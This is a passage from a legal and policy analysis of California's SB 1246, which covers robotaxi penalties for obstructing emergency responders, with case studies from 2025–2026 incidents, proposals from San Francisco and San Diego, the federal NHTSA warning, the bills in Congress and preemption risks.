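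Even if a court treated the power cut itself as an emergency event, cars that blocked only buses would not add to the total unless an emergency response official had requested a technician. A bus driver's report to the transit control room would probably not be enough.

### When an unanswered call becomes a request

Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call, which became famous, lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes.

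Press reports and legislative papers usually describe the long call as 53 minutes on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the caller waited that long before reaching anyone. The city's filing, however, gives 53 minutes as the length of the whole call and states that the caller spent most of it on hold. The filing doesn't give the subject of the call or when somebody answered.

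Suppose a dispatcher calls about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance in 2028 and nobody answers for 53 minutes. If the call itself counts as requesting a technician, the company passes the 30-minute limit 23 minutes before it answers. If the request has to reach a person, the 30 minutes start only when someone answers, and the car could block the ambulance for 83 minutes without a $10,000 penalty.

The company's reading of "requests" is more natural. People normally request something by telling somebody what they want. A dispatcher might call the emergency line for other reasons, such as finding out where a car is or asking a remote assistant to move it, and if nobody answers, the company can't know why the dispatcher called.

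But a dispatcher who calls the emergency line to ask for a technician has done everything expected under the law, and the company's interpretation would let it benefit from understaffing that line.

A sensible compromise would be to start the 30-minute period 30 seconds after the call began, since the law gives the company that long to answer. The city would still have to prove that the dispatcher was calling for a technician, perhaps with a note made during the call. SB 1246 doesn't contain this rule, though, and a judge could reject it as an addition to the text.

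An official beside the car could try its two-way voice device instead, although an overloaded company might not answer that either. If the emergency line plays a recorded message, the dispatcher could state the request and the location aloud, and a recording of the call would show when the request was made. Lurie's text at 5:46 p.m. reached Mawakana directly, but it reported the blocked fire truck without asking for a technician. It is also unclear whether a mayor counts as an emergency response official, since the statutory list is open-ended but names people such as dispatchers and police officers.

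The smaller penalty depends less on how long a dispatcher waits on hold. If the car had already alerted the company that it was stuck, the company would owe up to $5,000 for sending nobody, regardless of the hold time.

### How far the outage was beyond Waymo's control

A judge setting a penalty may consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control. Waymo did not cause the substation fire. The emergency management department told residents to stay at home, police had to direct traffic by hand, and a technician would have had to drive through the gridlock. San Francisco itself told the CPUC that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

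But Waymo had set the rule that made its cars wait for confirmation, and it kept taking passengers for almost six hours after the first signals went dark. Its quick fixes would help the city in court, because if software updates and an alert could prevent much of the problem, Waymo could probably have introduced them before the outage.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in Waymo's defence that its cars could have avoided the traffic jams if the company had let them cross without the extra check. That is a fair defence of the technology, but it would also support the city's argument that a choice by Waymo caused the delays.

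The city could also show that the phone problem was not new, which made it hard for Waymo to argue that the overloading of its emergency line in December was unforeseeable. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called Waymo's line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

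A court would therefore probably reduce a penalty for time a technician spent stuck in traffic, but not for time a dispatcher spent on hold.

### The grass fire near Redwood City

On 30 August 2025, shortly before 5 p.m., a burning car set fire to the grass beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, south of San Francisco. The flames jumped the freeway, and the California Highway Patrol closed it in both directions. Officers turned the stranded southbound drivers around and escorted them the wrong way back to an exit. One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo car with a passenger in the back seat.

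The car first tried to keep going south, then pulled onto the shoulder and had to reverse, according to The Almanac. An officer called Waymo's dispatch, which authorized him to take the wheel. He drove the car off the freeway to a park-and-ride lot, and Waymo later sent a private tow truck. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, Waymo's remote staff had tried and failed to free the car before it needed help through 911. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car during an emergency, although the company has its own roadside assistance team.

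Cortese's office says it took the officer "approximately 30 minutes to access and move the vehicle". That does not establish a violation of the 30-minute rule, because the figure is approximate, the penalty requires more than 30 minutes, and the office doesn't specify when the period began. The published accounts don't mention any official asking Waymo for a technician. The officer asked for help with the car and got permission to drive it himself. A 911 call from Waymo's staff would not start the 30 minutes either, because the request has to come from an official.

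On the known facts, the $10,000 penalty would not apply. The city or county would also have to show that the car was operating as a commercial vehicle. Waymo had no ride-hailing service in that area at the time and did not say whether the passenger was an employee.

A claim for the $5,000 penalty would be more realistic. Waymo's remote staff knew that the car was stuck near a fire, so SB 1246 would have required the company to send a technician immediately, even if an officer was willing to drive. The accounts mention only the tow truck that came later. If Waymo had sent nobody earlier, the city attorney or county counsel for that stretch of freeway could sue, but the Highway Patrol, whose officer drove the car, could not.

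## The gridlock of 4 July 2026 and the cities' own proposals

AB 1777's emergency duties had been in force for three days when San Francisco marked the country's 250th birthday with fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of the city, which has much less public transport than the usual site on the waterfront. Traffic in the Presidio and the neighbouring Marina district was gridlocked for hours, and dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in it.

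### How many cars, where and for how long

Nobody has published a reliable count of the stuck Waymos. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) included a contributed photograph, captioned as showing more than 30 Waymos stuck in the show's only parking area, which they blocked for hours. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), a witness who filmed the jam put the number at about 20, and a second video showed more elsewhere in the Presidio. Waymo referred to "several" vehicles and would not tell KQED how many had problems or how many its staff had to move. Police confirmed only that at least one autonomous vehicle was blocking traffic, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*.

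A fair estimate is that a few dozen robotaxis were caught in the jam. Probably fewer would have been unable to move on a clear road, since some were just waiting in traffic like the other cars.

The best-known blockage was a line of stalled cars on Edie Road, which connects to a roundabout in the Presidio. Some drivers said they were still at a standstill after 1:30 a.m., more than four hours after the show began. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the gridlock stranded many people in the Marina until early Sunday. It is not known how long any particular Waymo car blocked a lane.

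The DMV should be able to find this out for the cars that needed a tow, because those belong in Waymo's quarterly report on immobilized cars, but the DMV doesn't have to publish the report.

### Was it Waymo's fault?

Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". It said many of its cars drove away once the roads cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled and needed a tow. Its roadside team worked with local authorities and emergency services to remove them.

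The congestion was extreme. The city's transport agency admitted that its system could not handle the crowd. A plan for bus lanes on Chestnut Street fell through, and an emergency blocked the Van Ness Avenue bus lane for part of the evening. One passenger, whose bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes, blamed drivers who ignored traffic laws.

Uber, which competes with Waymo, told the city's supervisors that obstructions by Waymo cars had led to the gridlock, but its own figures don't establish that. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by 9 p.m., before the fireworks started, 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote that Waymo's cars struggled before the show and were immobilized in traffic lanes by the end of it. On that timeline, the crowd probably caused the gridlock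 and the robotaxis made it worse. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

The flat batteries are harder to excuse, because Waymo could have kept cars with little charge away from an event the city had announced in advance.

Lost phone service, which many people in the area reported, may also have contributed. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 that a car with no connection can't get remote help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo has not said whether its cars lost their connections that night. When ten Cruise cars stalled in 2023, the company blamed a festival crowd's phone use.

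### Geofencing and the first responders

There is no public record of whether officials sent Waymo a geofencing message that night. They may not yet have been able to send one under the new rules, because if San Francisco gave the required notice on 1 July, Waymo had until mid-August to supply the information needed. The city could still have asked Waymo informally, as it did during the power cut in December.

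There is also no published case of a Waymo car delaying a fire engine or ambulance on 4 July. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked the fire department and other agencies to explain within two weeks how the robotaxis had affected emergency response. Their answers do not appear to be public.

Firefighters described a wider problem. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said officers had written 31 internal reports on autonomous vehicles, but did not specify the period they covered. Engines sometimes end up "nose to nose with a Waymo" that has detected the siren and stopped. Crews can scan a QR code on the car to report that it is in the way, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

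In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, described long lines of robotaxis in which the first car can't determine what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights". The videos from the Presidio fit this description. If freeing the first car lets the others go, sending a technician to each car would be a slow way to clear the line.

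### Would the 2028 penalty have applied?

On the known facts, San Francisco could not have won the $10,000 penalty. The 30-minute wait would probably have been the easiest part to prove, since a car with a flat battery in gridlock is likely to wait longer than that for a tow. But the 30 minutes start only when an official requests a technician. Waymo mentioned working with local authorities, which suggests that somebody asked for help but doesn't show when or in what words.

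The city would also have to show that there was an emergency or a police operation. SB 1246 defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, and a fireworks show is neither, even when more people come than planned. A city attorney could argue that officers clearing the streets were conducting a "law enforcement operation", a term the act doesn't define. It would be much easier to show that one car had held up one ambulance. An empty Waymo car caught fire that night, and putting it out would have been an emergency operation, but there is no report that the car blocked anyone for half an hour.

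Waymo could also argue that SB 1246 doesn't cover Edie Road, which is in the Presidio. The Presidio is a former army post within San Francisco's boundaries, but it is federal land, where many state laws passed after the federal government took control do not apply. The city would have a stronger case over cars that stalled in the Marina.

The $5,000 penalty can apply without an emergency. A car that runs out of charge in a traffic lane triggers the duty to send a technician immediately, so the case would depend on when Waymo's roadside team set out. If the company had failed to send anyone to 20 such cars, the maximum penalty would have been $100,000. Ordinary congestion would not have required Waymo to warn the city of a fleetwide failure, but a lost connection that stopped many cars at once might have.

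Any judge setting a penalty could take the crowd into account as something outside Waymo's control. The charge in the batteries was within it.

### San Francisco's plan to charge for delays

A week after the fireworks, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that Supervisor Connie Chan had proposed charging the companies when their cars cause a false emergency report or impede an emergency response. She called the charge a "cost recovery fee" rather than a fine.

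That choice of words affects how much the city could collect. Unlike a fine, which can punish, a cost recovery fee should be limited to what the incident cost the city, such as the time of a crew sent out on a needless call. When a robotaxi delays an ambulance, most of the harm falls on the patient, and the city's extra cost may be small. But Chan's description includes no requirement of a 30-minute wait, so the fee could have covered many of the 2023 incidents that SB 1246's larger penalty would miss, including the engine shut in its station for eight minutes.

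Chan gave no amounts or legal basis. Her office said the city attorney was drafting the measure, which should reach the full Board of Supervisors in the coming months and might take effect by the end of the year. The Voice (2026) reported that she was still working on the draft on 28 July. By early December there was no sign that the Board had voted on it.

Chan had already asked the city attorney to draft legislation on robotaxis in May 2023, according to the SF Standard (2023). In 2024 she was the lead sponsor of a San Francisco Board of Supervisors resolution backing state bills that would have barred robotaxi services from a city until it passed an ordinance authorizing them.

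Lurie instead wrote to state Transportation Secretary Toks Omishakin on 16 July, asking for standards requiring companies to show they are ready for major events before they deploy. Companies would also have to clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly and share live data with local agencies, according to the trade site EVwire. Mandelman wanted state regulators to consider banning robotaxis from the streets during major events. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) notes that Lurie appears not to have gone that far. Later that month, the mayor also backed a bill in Congress on robotaxis and emergencies.

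### Why a city cannot write its own robotaxi rules

Two state laws limit Chan's fee. Section 21 of the Vehicle Code forbids cities to pass ordinances on matters the code covers, or to charge a fine or fee for violating it, unless the code expressly lets them. That probably blocks any fee that looks like a traffic fine, so the city has to present the charge as payment for an emergency service. California's constitution also treats most local charges as taxes, which need voters' approval, unless an exception applies. The exception for services lets a city recover only its reasonable costs, so a fee above those costs may be an unlawful tax.

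The fee for false emergency reports is more likely to be lawful, because calling an ambulance unnecessarily is not a traffic violation. Charging for a blocked fire engine is legally riskier, because the Vehicle Code already regulates stopping in the road and yielding to emergency vehicles. SB 1246 neither forbids nor authorizes the fee.

Cities would find it even harder to limit the service itself. The DMV and the CPUC control the permits, and the state constitution bars cities from regulating matters that the Legislature has assigned to the CPUC. Cortese's failed Senate Bill 915 would have given cities the power, which they now lack, to cap the number of cars, restrict service hours and set maximum fares, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It would also have let them set fees for moving violations and for obstructing traffic, which is close to what Chan wants to do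 without a state law.

Cities have some indirect leverage. A 2022 resolution by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors listed kerb management, tax incentives, fee waivers and approvals for vehicle charging among the things the city could offer or withhold. In 2023 the supervisors took up a retired Teamsters official's appeal against a permit for Waymo to use a private garage. Such decisions can make it harder to run a fleet, but they don't control how a car responds to an approaching fire engine.

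### San Diego asks for a decision of its own

On 14 September 2026, about two weeks after Waymo opened to the public in San Diego, the city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Council members Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert campaigned for the resolution alongside transport workers and labour leaders, so jobs were probably a motive as well as safety. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, linked the vote to recent cases of robotaxis getting in the way of first responders.

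The San Diego City Council passed a resolution asking the Legislature for the power to regulate autonomous vehicles, which the city doesn't have. The resolution itself regulates nothing, despite the headline of Times of San Diego's *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles* (2026). The region's transit board had voted 12 to 1 in January to make a similar request. In Los Angeles, the head of the transport department recommended in September 2025 that the council support bills giving cities control over deployment (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*).

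Newsom signed SB 1246 sixteen days after San Diego's vote, but the law did not satisfy the city. Murga (2026) reports in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials again called for more control in November, after the DMV's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The ban weakens the argument that state regulators won't act, but it still allows Waymo to use city streets and may even increase the number of its cars there.

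### A right to sue instead of a right to regulate

The proposals differ mainly in when a city could act and whose permission it would need.

| Measure | When a city could use it | What the city would get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's fee | After a false emergency report or a delayed response | Its costs, in amounts not yet announced | No sign of a vote |
| Lurie's request | Before major events, through state regulators | Proof that companies are ready, and live data | A request to the state |
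| San Diego's resolution | Before and during a robotaxi service | A decision on whether and how it operates | Needs a new state law |
| SB 915 (2024) | Before and during a robotaxi service | Limits on fleets, hours and fares, and fees for obstruction | Failed in committee |
| SB 1246 | After an incident | A right to sue for up to $10,000 or $5,000, depending on the violation | Law, applying from July 2028 |

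SB 1246 gives cities the least control over the service, but it avoids the legal weakness of Chan's plan because the state creates the penalty. It also gives small cities the same right to sue as San Francisco, without each having to write and defend an ordinance. Its weakness is that a lawsuit months later does not help people trying to leave a fireworks show.

A city can do more to prepare for a planned event. San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 3 September about Fleet Week, the October air show and naval festival, which officials expected to draw more than a million visitors. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that robotaxis faced restrictions at the festival, which transit officials based on "lessons learned" from 4 July. It is unclear whether the restrictions were binding or relied on the companies' agreement. A city can close streets to all traffic for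 an event, which keeps robotaxis out without a special rule for them, but it can't plan closures for an unexpected power cut.

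## The federal warning of July 2026 and the bills in Congress

On 8 July 2026, four days after San Francisco's fireworks, the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers of driverless cars to keep their vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed a federal law on the same problem. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would override some state laws on autonomous vehicles, and it is unclear how much of SB 1246 would survive.

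### What the letter asked for

In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles in general, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote that there was a "clear pattern" of the vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). The letter describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It names no company, city or date and gives no number of cases, so it is impossible to tell how many of the incidents happened outside California.

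At least one case that fits the description happened in Nevada. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Zoox told NHTSA about the incident on 25 June, so the agency knew about it when Morrison wrote.

Morrison asked companies to put their resources into the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings "by month's end to hear your solutions". The letter sets no deadline for a repair and no standard that a car must meet. Fischer (2026) therefore described it as a call to action, not a binding rule, in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing. The Next Web, however, presented the end of the month as the deadline for the repair in the headline of *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

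A week later, Morrison still planned to meet the developers in the coming weeks, according to Transport Topics (2026). Neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have published an account of any meeting, so it isn't known what the companies offered to do.

### The powers behind it

The letter refers to NHTSA's "enforcement authority" without citing a statute. Under federal vehicle safety law, the agency can demand information from a manufacturer, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the defect poses an unreasonable risk. A company that fails to recall a defective vehicle can face civil penalties.

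Morrison called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but can't cope with a situation it will meet on the road. He added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". These remarks suggest that NHTSA was prepared to treat the problem as a safety defect, which would require the company to correct every car running the same software.

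This power is of little use to a fire captain when a robotaxi is blocking the station doors. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed, but those penalties come mainly from state law. NHTSA has no equivalent fine for a single blocked ambulance. NHTSA is much better placed to deal with a fault that recurs in several states, which no city attorney could do.

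### Recalls before and after the letter

Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected robotaxis in July. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. One car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it as it reversed, and firefighters then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no other similar events. It released new software to the affected cars on 15 July.

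Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before the date on Morrison's letter, although The Next Web presented the recall as following directly from the letter. The company had been discussing the incident with NHTSA since late June, so private pressure may have contributed to the decision.

Before the letter, Waymo had also recalled its software because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. Its safety board decided on the recall on 8 June, according to a report published by NHTSA (2026). The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and at responding to emergency vehicles when they might be in one. Waymo told the agency that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, a month before the date the press gave for the resumption of rides. The difference may reflect a gradual return.

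The update did not end the problem. California's DMV, not NHTSA, barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents in November.

NHTSA had opened a separate inquiry into Waymo on 6 November, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry concerns whether an earlier software recall kept the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November 2025. The case, which does not involve fire engines, shows how long a federal check on a software repair can take to begin.

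As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NHTSA has ordered a recall or fined a company for interfering with first responders since the letter.

### More leverage over Zoox than over Waymo

NHTSA granted Zoox a two-year exemption on 30 July. The agency's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* excuses the company from parts of eight federal vehicle standards. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* that the exemption lets Zoox run vehicles without steering wheels or pedals.

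The exemption requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops in the road, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates, according to Carrier Management (2026). Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. NHTSA can therefore threaten Zoox's business over repeated blockages without first proving a defect. It can't use this threat against Waymo, whose cars have conventional controls and don't need the exemption.

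The agency also announced that it was updating its guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. The update will cover how cars should interact with emergency crews, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The guidance is not binding, and binding performance standards will take longer. Morrison expected the first by the end of the Trump administration, which is due to end in January 2029. SB 1246 starts to apply six months before that.

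### Mullin's bill

Mullin announced his bill on 28 July outside a San Francisco fire station, according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026). His office presented it as a response to the interference Morrison had described. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported it.

The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would extend two of California's existing duties nationwide and add a federal standard. Companies would also have to give emergency agencies a guide to their vehicles before operating in an area, along with a short "rescue sheet" for use at the scene. Both documents would explain how to move, disable and tow the vehicle, reach its passengers and recover its video after an incident. The Transportation Department would publish them on a searchable website.

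| | California law | Mullin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Answer within 30 seconds | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Geofencing message | Send the order to the fleet within two minutes | Comply within two minutes |
| Technician | Send one immediately, from July 2028 | No explicit duty |
| Time to clear the road | 30 minutes from a request, from July 2028, if the car is blocking emergency work | No fixed limit |
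| Enforcement | DMV, and city or county lawyers for some duties | Federal government |

The geofencing rule in Mullin's bill is stricter than California's, which sets a deadline only for sending the order. After two minutes, a car with no human driver could operate in the area only to leave it. The bill doesn't make clear whether a car that has broken down there is still "operating".

It also defines a stoppage more broadly, to include a car that stops in a traffic lane and needs a remote assistant's help, even if it then drives away. California's quarterly reports leave out such cars. But Mullin's bill would only require companies to explain how responders should deal with these events, not to report each one.

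Violations of the main duties would carry the civil penalties in existing vehicle safety law, which are up to $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation. These amounts are far higher than SB 1246's, but a city could not bring the case or keep the money.

The department would have two years to write the federal standard, and companies would then have another year to comply, or two if they got an extension for vehicles already on the road. Even if Congress passed the same text at the start of 2027, companies wouldn't have to meet the standard until about 2030.

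By early December 2026, no committee appeared to have voted on the bill. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Mullin or another member will have to introduce it again.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 5 February. Its central requirement is that manufacturers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They would have to give it to the government on request. The safety case would have to explain how the manufacturer's cars detect and respond to emergency vehicles and personnel, and how they obey state and local traffic laws.

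In return, a state could not prohibit a manufacturer from making, selling or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle covered by such a safety case. The manufacturer would have to develop the safety case to get this protection, but the government would not have to approve it first. States also could not require manufacturers to report crashes that fall under a new federal reporting system.

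The same clause leaves states and cities their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance and "congestion management", among other things, although a court could still disagree with a state about what counts as a traffic law. The clause as introduced is therefore much narrower than some descriptions of it. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would preempt state AV laws, and California's Senate Judiciary Committee described the clause as covering all of them.

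An industry group that represents Waymo pushed for the bill, and unions opposed it. Safety campaigners objected to the wider package of vehicle bills. Testifying for the Center for Auto Safety in January, Brooks (2026) argued that some of the proposals would eliminate state and local consumer laws that protect road users.

Latta had released a draft with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Bloomberg Government called the bill bipartisan, but the subcommittee sent it to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee on 10 February by only 12 votes to 11, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists only Republican cosponsors.

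In June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee left the main AV provisions out of its vehicle safety bill, but its leaders hoped to add them to a larger highway funding package. On 22 July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary AV pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". There was no sign by early December that Congress had enacted the SELF DRIVE Act, alone or as part of another bill. Like Mullin's bill, it will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

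### Three ways federal law can displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognize three forms of preemption, which the Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its April analysis of SB 1246.

**Express preemption** applies when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. The SELF DRIVE Act's clause on state bans is one example. Another is in existing vehicle safety law, which requires a state standard to be identical to any federal standard covering the same aspect of a vehicle's performance.

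**Field preemption** applies when Congress intends federal law to govern a whole subject, even if no federal rule addresses the particular point. It would be a weak argument against SB 1246 because the existing federal vehicle safety law allows identical state standards, and states have always licensed drivers and policed their roads.

Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. No federal rule stops a company from sending a technician to a stalled car, so it can comply with that part of SB 1246 without breaking federal law. Whether the bill obstructs Congress's purpose is harder to predict because that depends on how a court describes the purpose.

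### SB 1246, part by part

No court has considered whether federal law preempts any part of SB 1246. The table gives a rough assessment of the risk of preemption under existing law and under the SELF DRIVE Act as introduced.

| Part of SB 1246 | Under existing federal law | Under the SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 penalty for blocking emergency work | Low risk | Low risk; traffic laws survive |
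| Technicians and outage warnings | Low risk | Low risk |
| Location and licensing of remote drivers | Low risk | Fairly low risk |
| Remote control of vehicles without steering wheels | Some risk, and more if NHTSA adopts a standard on it | High risk where the DMV refuses deployment |
| Permit certificates for emergency lines and remote staffing | Low risk | Some risk where the DMV refuses an expansion |
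| Quarterly records | Low risk | Crash reports at risk; records of stalled cars probably survive |
| Voluntary police training | Very low risk | Very low risk |

The $10,000 penalty is based on the state's traditional power to keep roads clear. A company could object that it is not an ordinary traffic law, because it applies only to autonomous vehicles and the manufacturer would probably have to pay it. The wording of the SELF DRIVE Act helps the state, because it protects consumer laws only if they are "generally applicable" but sets no such condition for traffic laws. The penalty also leaves the company free to sell and run its cars, and applies only when a car has been in the way for too long.

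Section 38803, on remote control of vehicles without a steering wheel, is more exposed to a preemption challenge because it comes closer to regulating the vehicle itself, and the DMV can't permit deployment of a vehicle that doesn't comply. No federal standard covers this kind of remote control. If NHTSA adopts one, a company will argue that California's has to match it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* shows that the agency was already revising its standard on transmission shifting, though nothing suggests that the revision will cover remote control.

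Under the SELF DRIVE Act, Zoox could argue that refusing deployment prohibits it "in part" from introducing its vehicle into interstate commerce. California would answer that the clause covers making and selling vehicles, not operating them on a road. That answer is weaker against Zoox than against an ordinary carmaker, because Zoox runs its vehicles itself and has never offered them for sale, so it has no use for them if they are kept off the road. If a court accepted Zoox's argument, much of the DMV's permit system would be open to the same challenge, since it also keeps vehicles off the road until a company meets the state's conditions.

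The rule on records would probably survive in part. The federal ban covers information about serious crashes, including those that send someone to hospital or require a tow. It doesn't cover a car that merely stalls in front of an ambulance, so the DMV could still collect the times that matter most for the 30-minute penalty. The bigger loss would be the crash reports that the DMV's April rules require. The Assembly Transportation Committee noted that companies must keep filing these with the state even if the federal government drops its reporting requirement, a safeguard the SELF DRIVE Act would remove.

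Driverless trucks are a separate case because federal law already preempts some state safety rules for commercial vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill that a House committee approved 62 to 2 in May, would confirm that this preemption applies to autonomous trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* concluded that the bill could preempt at least some state and local regulation. A trucking company might therefore have a better argument against SB 1246's staffing duties than Waymo would.

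Mullin's bill is less likely to override California's law, because it contains no preemption clause and calls for a "minimum standard", which suggests that states could demand more. A company could use the same staff to answer California's emergency line and the federal one, and could send a technician without breaking any federal duty.

### How dropping the override reduced the risk

The March version of SB 1246 would have required every commercial driverless vehicle to carry an emergency steering wheel that a firefighter or technician could use. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that this conflicted with the SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill that would allow vehicles without manual controls. The committee considered it speculative whether Congress would ever pass the bill, and concluded in April that preemption "is not an issue" at that time.

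That was a fair judgement about the SELF DRIVE Act, but the committee did not consider whether SB 1246 conflicted with the federal vehicle safety law already in force. The Assembly Transportation Committee did so in June and warned that federal law might preempt some provisions. By then the bill no longer required a steering wheel, but it still required every commercial driverless vehicle to have an override system that let people at the scene disable the vehicle and put it in neutral. The Assembly committee objected particularly to letting the California Highway Patrol set design parameters for that system, which it saw as more of a federal matter.

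It recommended requiring the override only in vehicles that already had controls for a human driver. For other vehicles, remote staff would have to be able to move the vehicle or make it safe to move. The enacted law keeps the remote duties but does not require an override.

The change mattered more after 30 July, when NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy its vehicle without a steering wheel. Under the March wording, California would have required equipment that the federal regulator had just let Zoox leave out. Zoox could have relied on *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. Zoox would have had a serious case, but it might still have lost because its exemption covered one company, while the choice in *Geier* was open to the whole industry.

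Under the enacted law, Zoox can keep its design if its remote staff can do what section 38803 requires. They may already be able to do part of it, since a remote employee guided the car in Las Vegas back out of the smoke.

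## How the Legislature narrowed the bill between March and August 2026

The Legislature removed many requirements from SB 1246 before sending it to the Governor, including the emergency steering wheel. Senator Dave Cortese introduced the bill on 19 February 2026 and amended it on 24 March, according to FastDemocracy. Under the March version, a company would have owed $10,000 whenever one of its cars interfered with an emergency, however briefly. The enacted penalty is up to $10,000 and applies only if a car is still in the way more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

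### How the penalty shrank

The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the March penalties in full. The middle column below comes from the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, and the last column comes from the bill text on GovBuddy.

| What happens | March version | July version | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that can still drive blocks a lane for more than 5 minutes | $1,000 | No penalty | No penalty |
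| A car blocks a lane for more than 30 minutes | $5,000 | No penalty for the blockage alone | No penalty for the blockage alone |
| A car interferes with an emergency | $10,000, with no minimum time | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes from a request |
| The company breaches its permit or the rules on its operations | $5,000 | Up to $5,000 | No penalty under the act |
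| The company commits three or more violations | Grounds for suspending, revoking or changing its permits | Not mentioned | No such rule |

The March version already contained a 30-minute limit, but it covered ordinary obstructions, not just emergencies. A company had 30 minutes to clear a lane, junction or bus lane if it had to send staff or a tow truck, and five minutes if the car could still drive. Both periods began when the obstruction was detected.

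On 22 June the Assembly Transportation Committee recommended deleting the penalties for ordinary obstructions. It kept the $10,000 penalty for emergencies but added the 30-minute limit, which would now start when an official made a request.

The change would have made a large difference to the penalties for earlier incidents. In June 2023, a driverless car blocked Engine 2 inside its San Francisco station for more than eight minutes. The March version would have made the company liable for $10,000, while the enacted law would impose no penalty for the delay itself. If 20 Waymo cars each blocked a lane for more than half an hour on 4 July 2026, penalties under the March version could have reached $100,000, even without an emergency.

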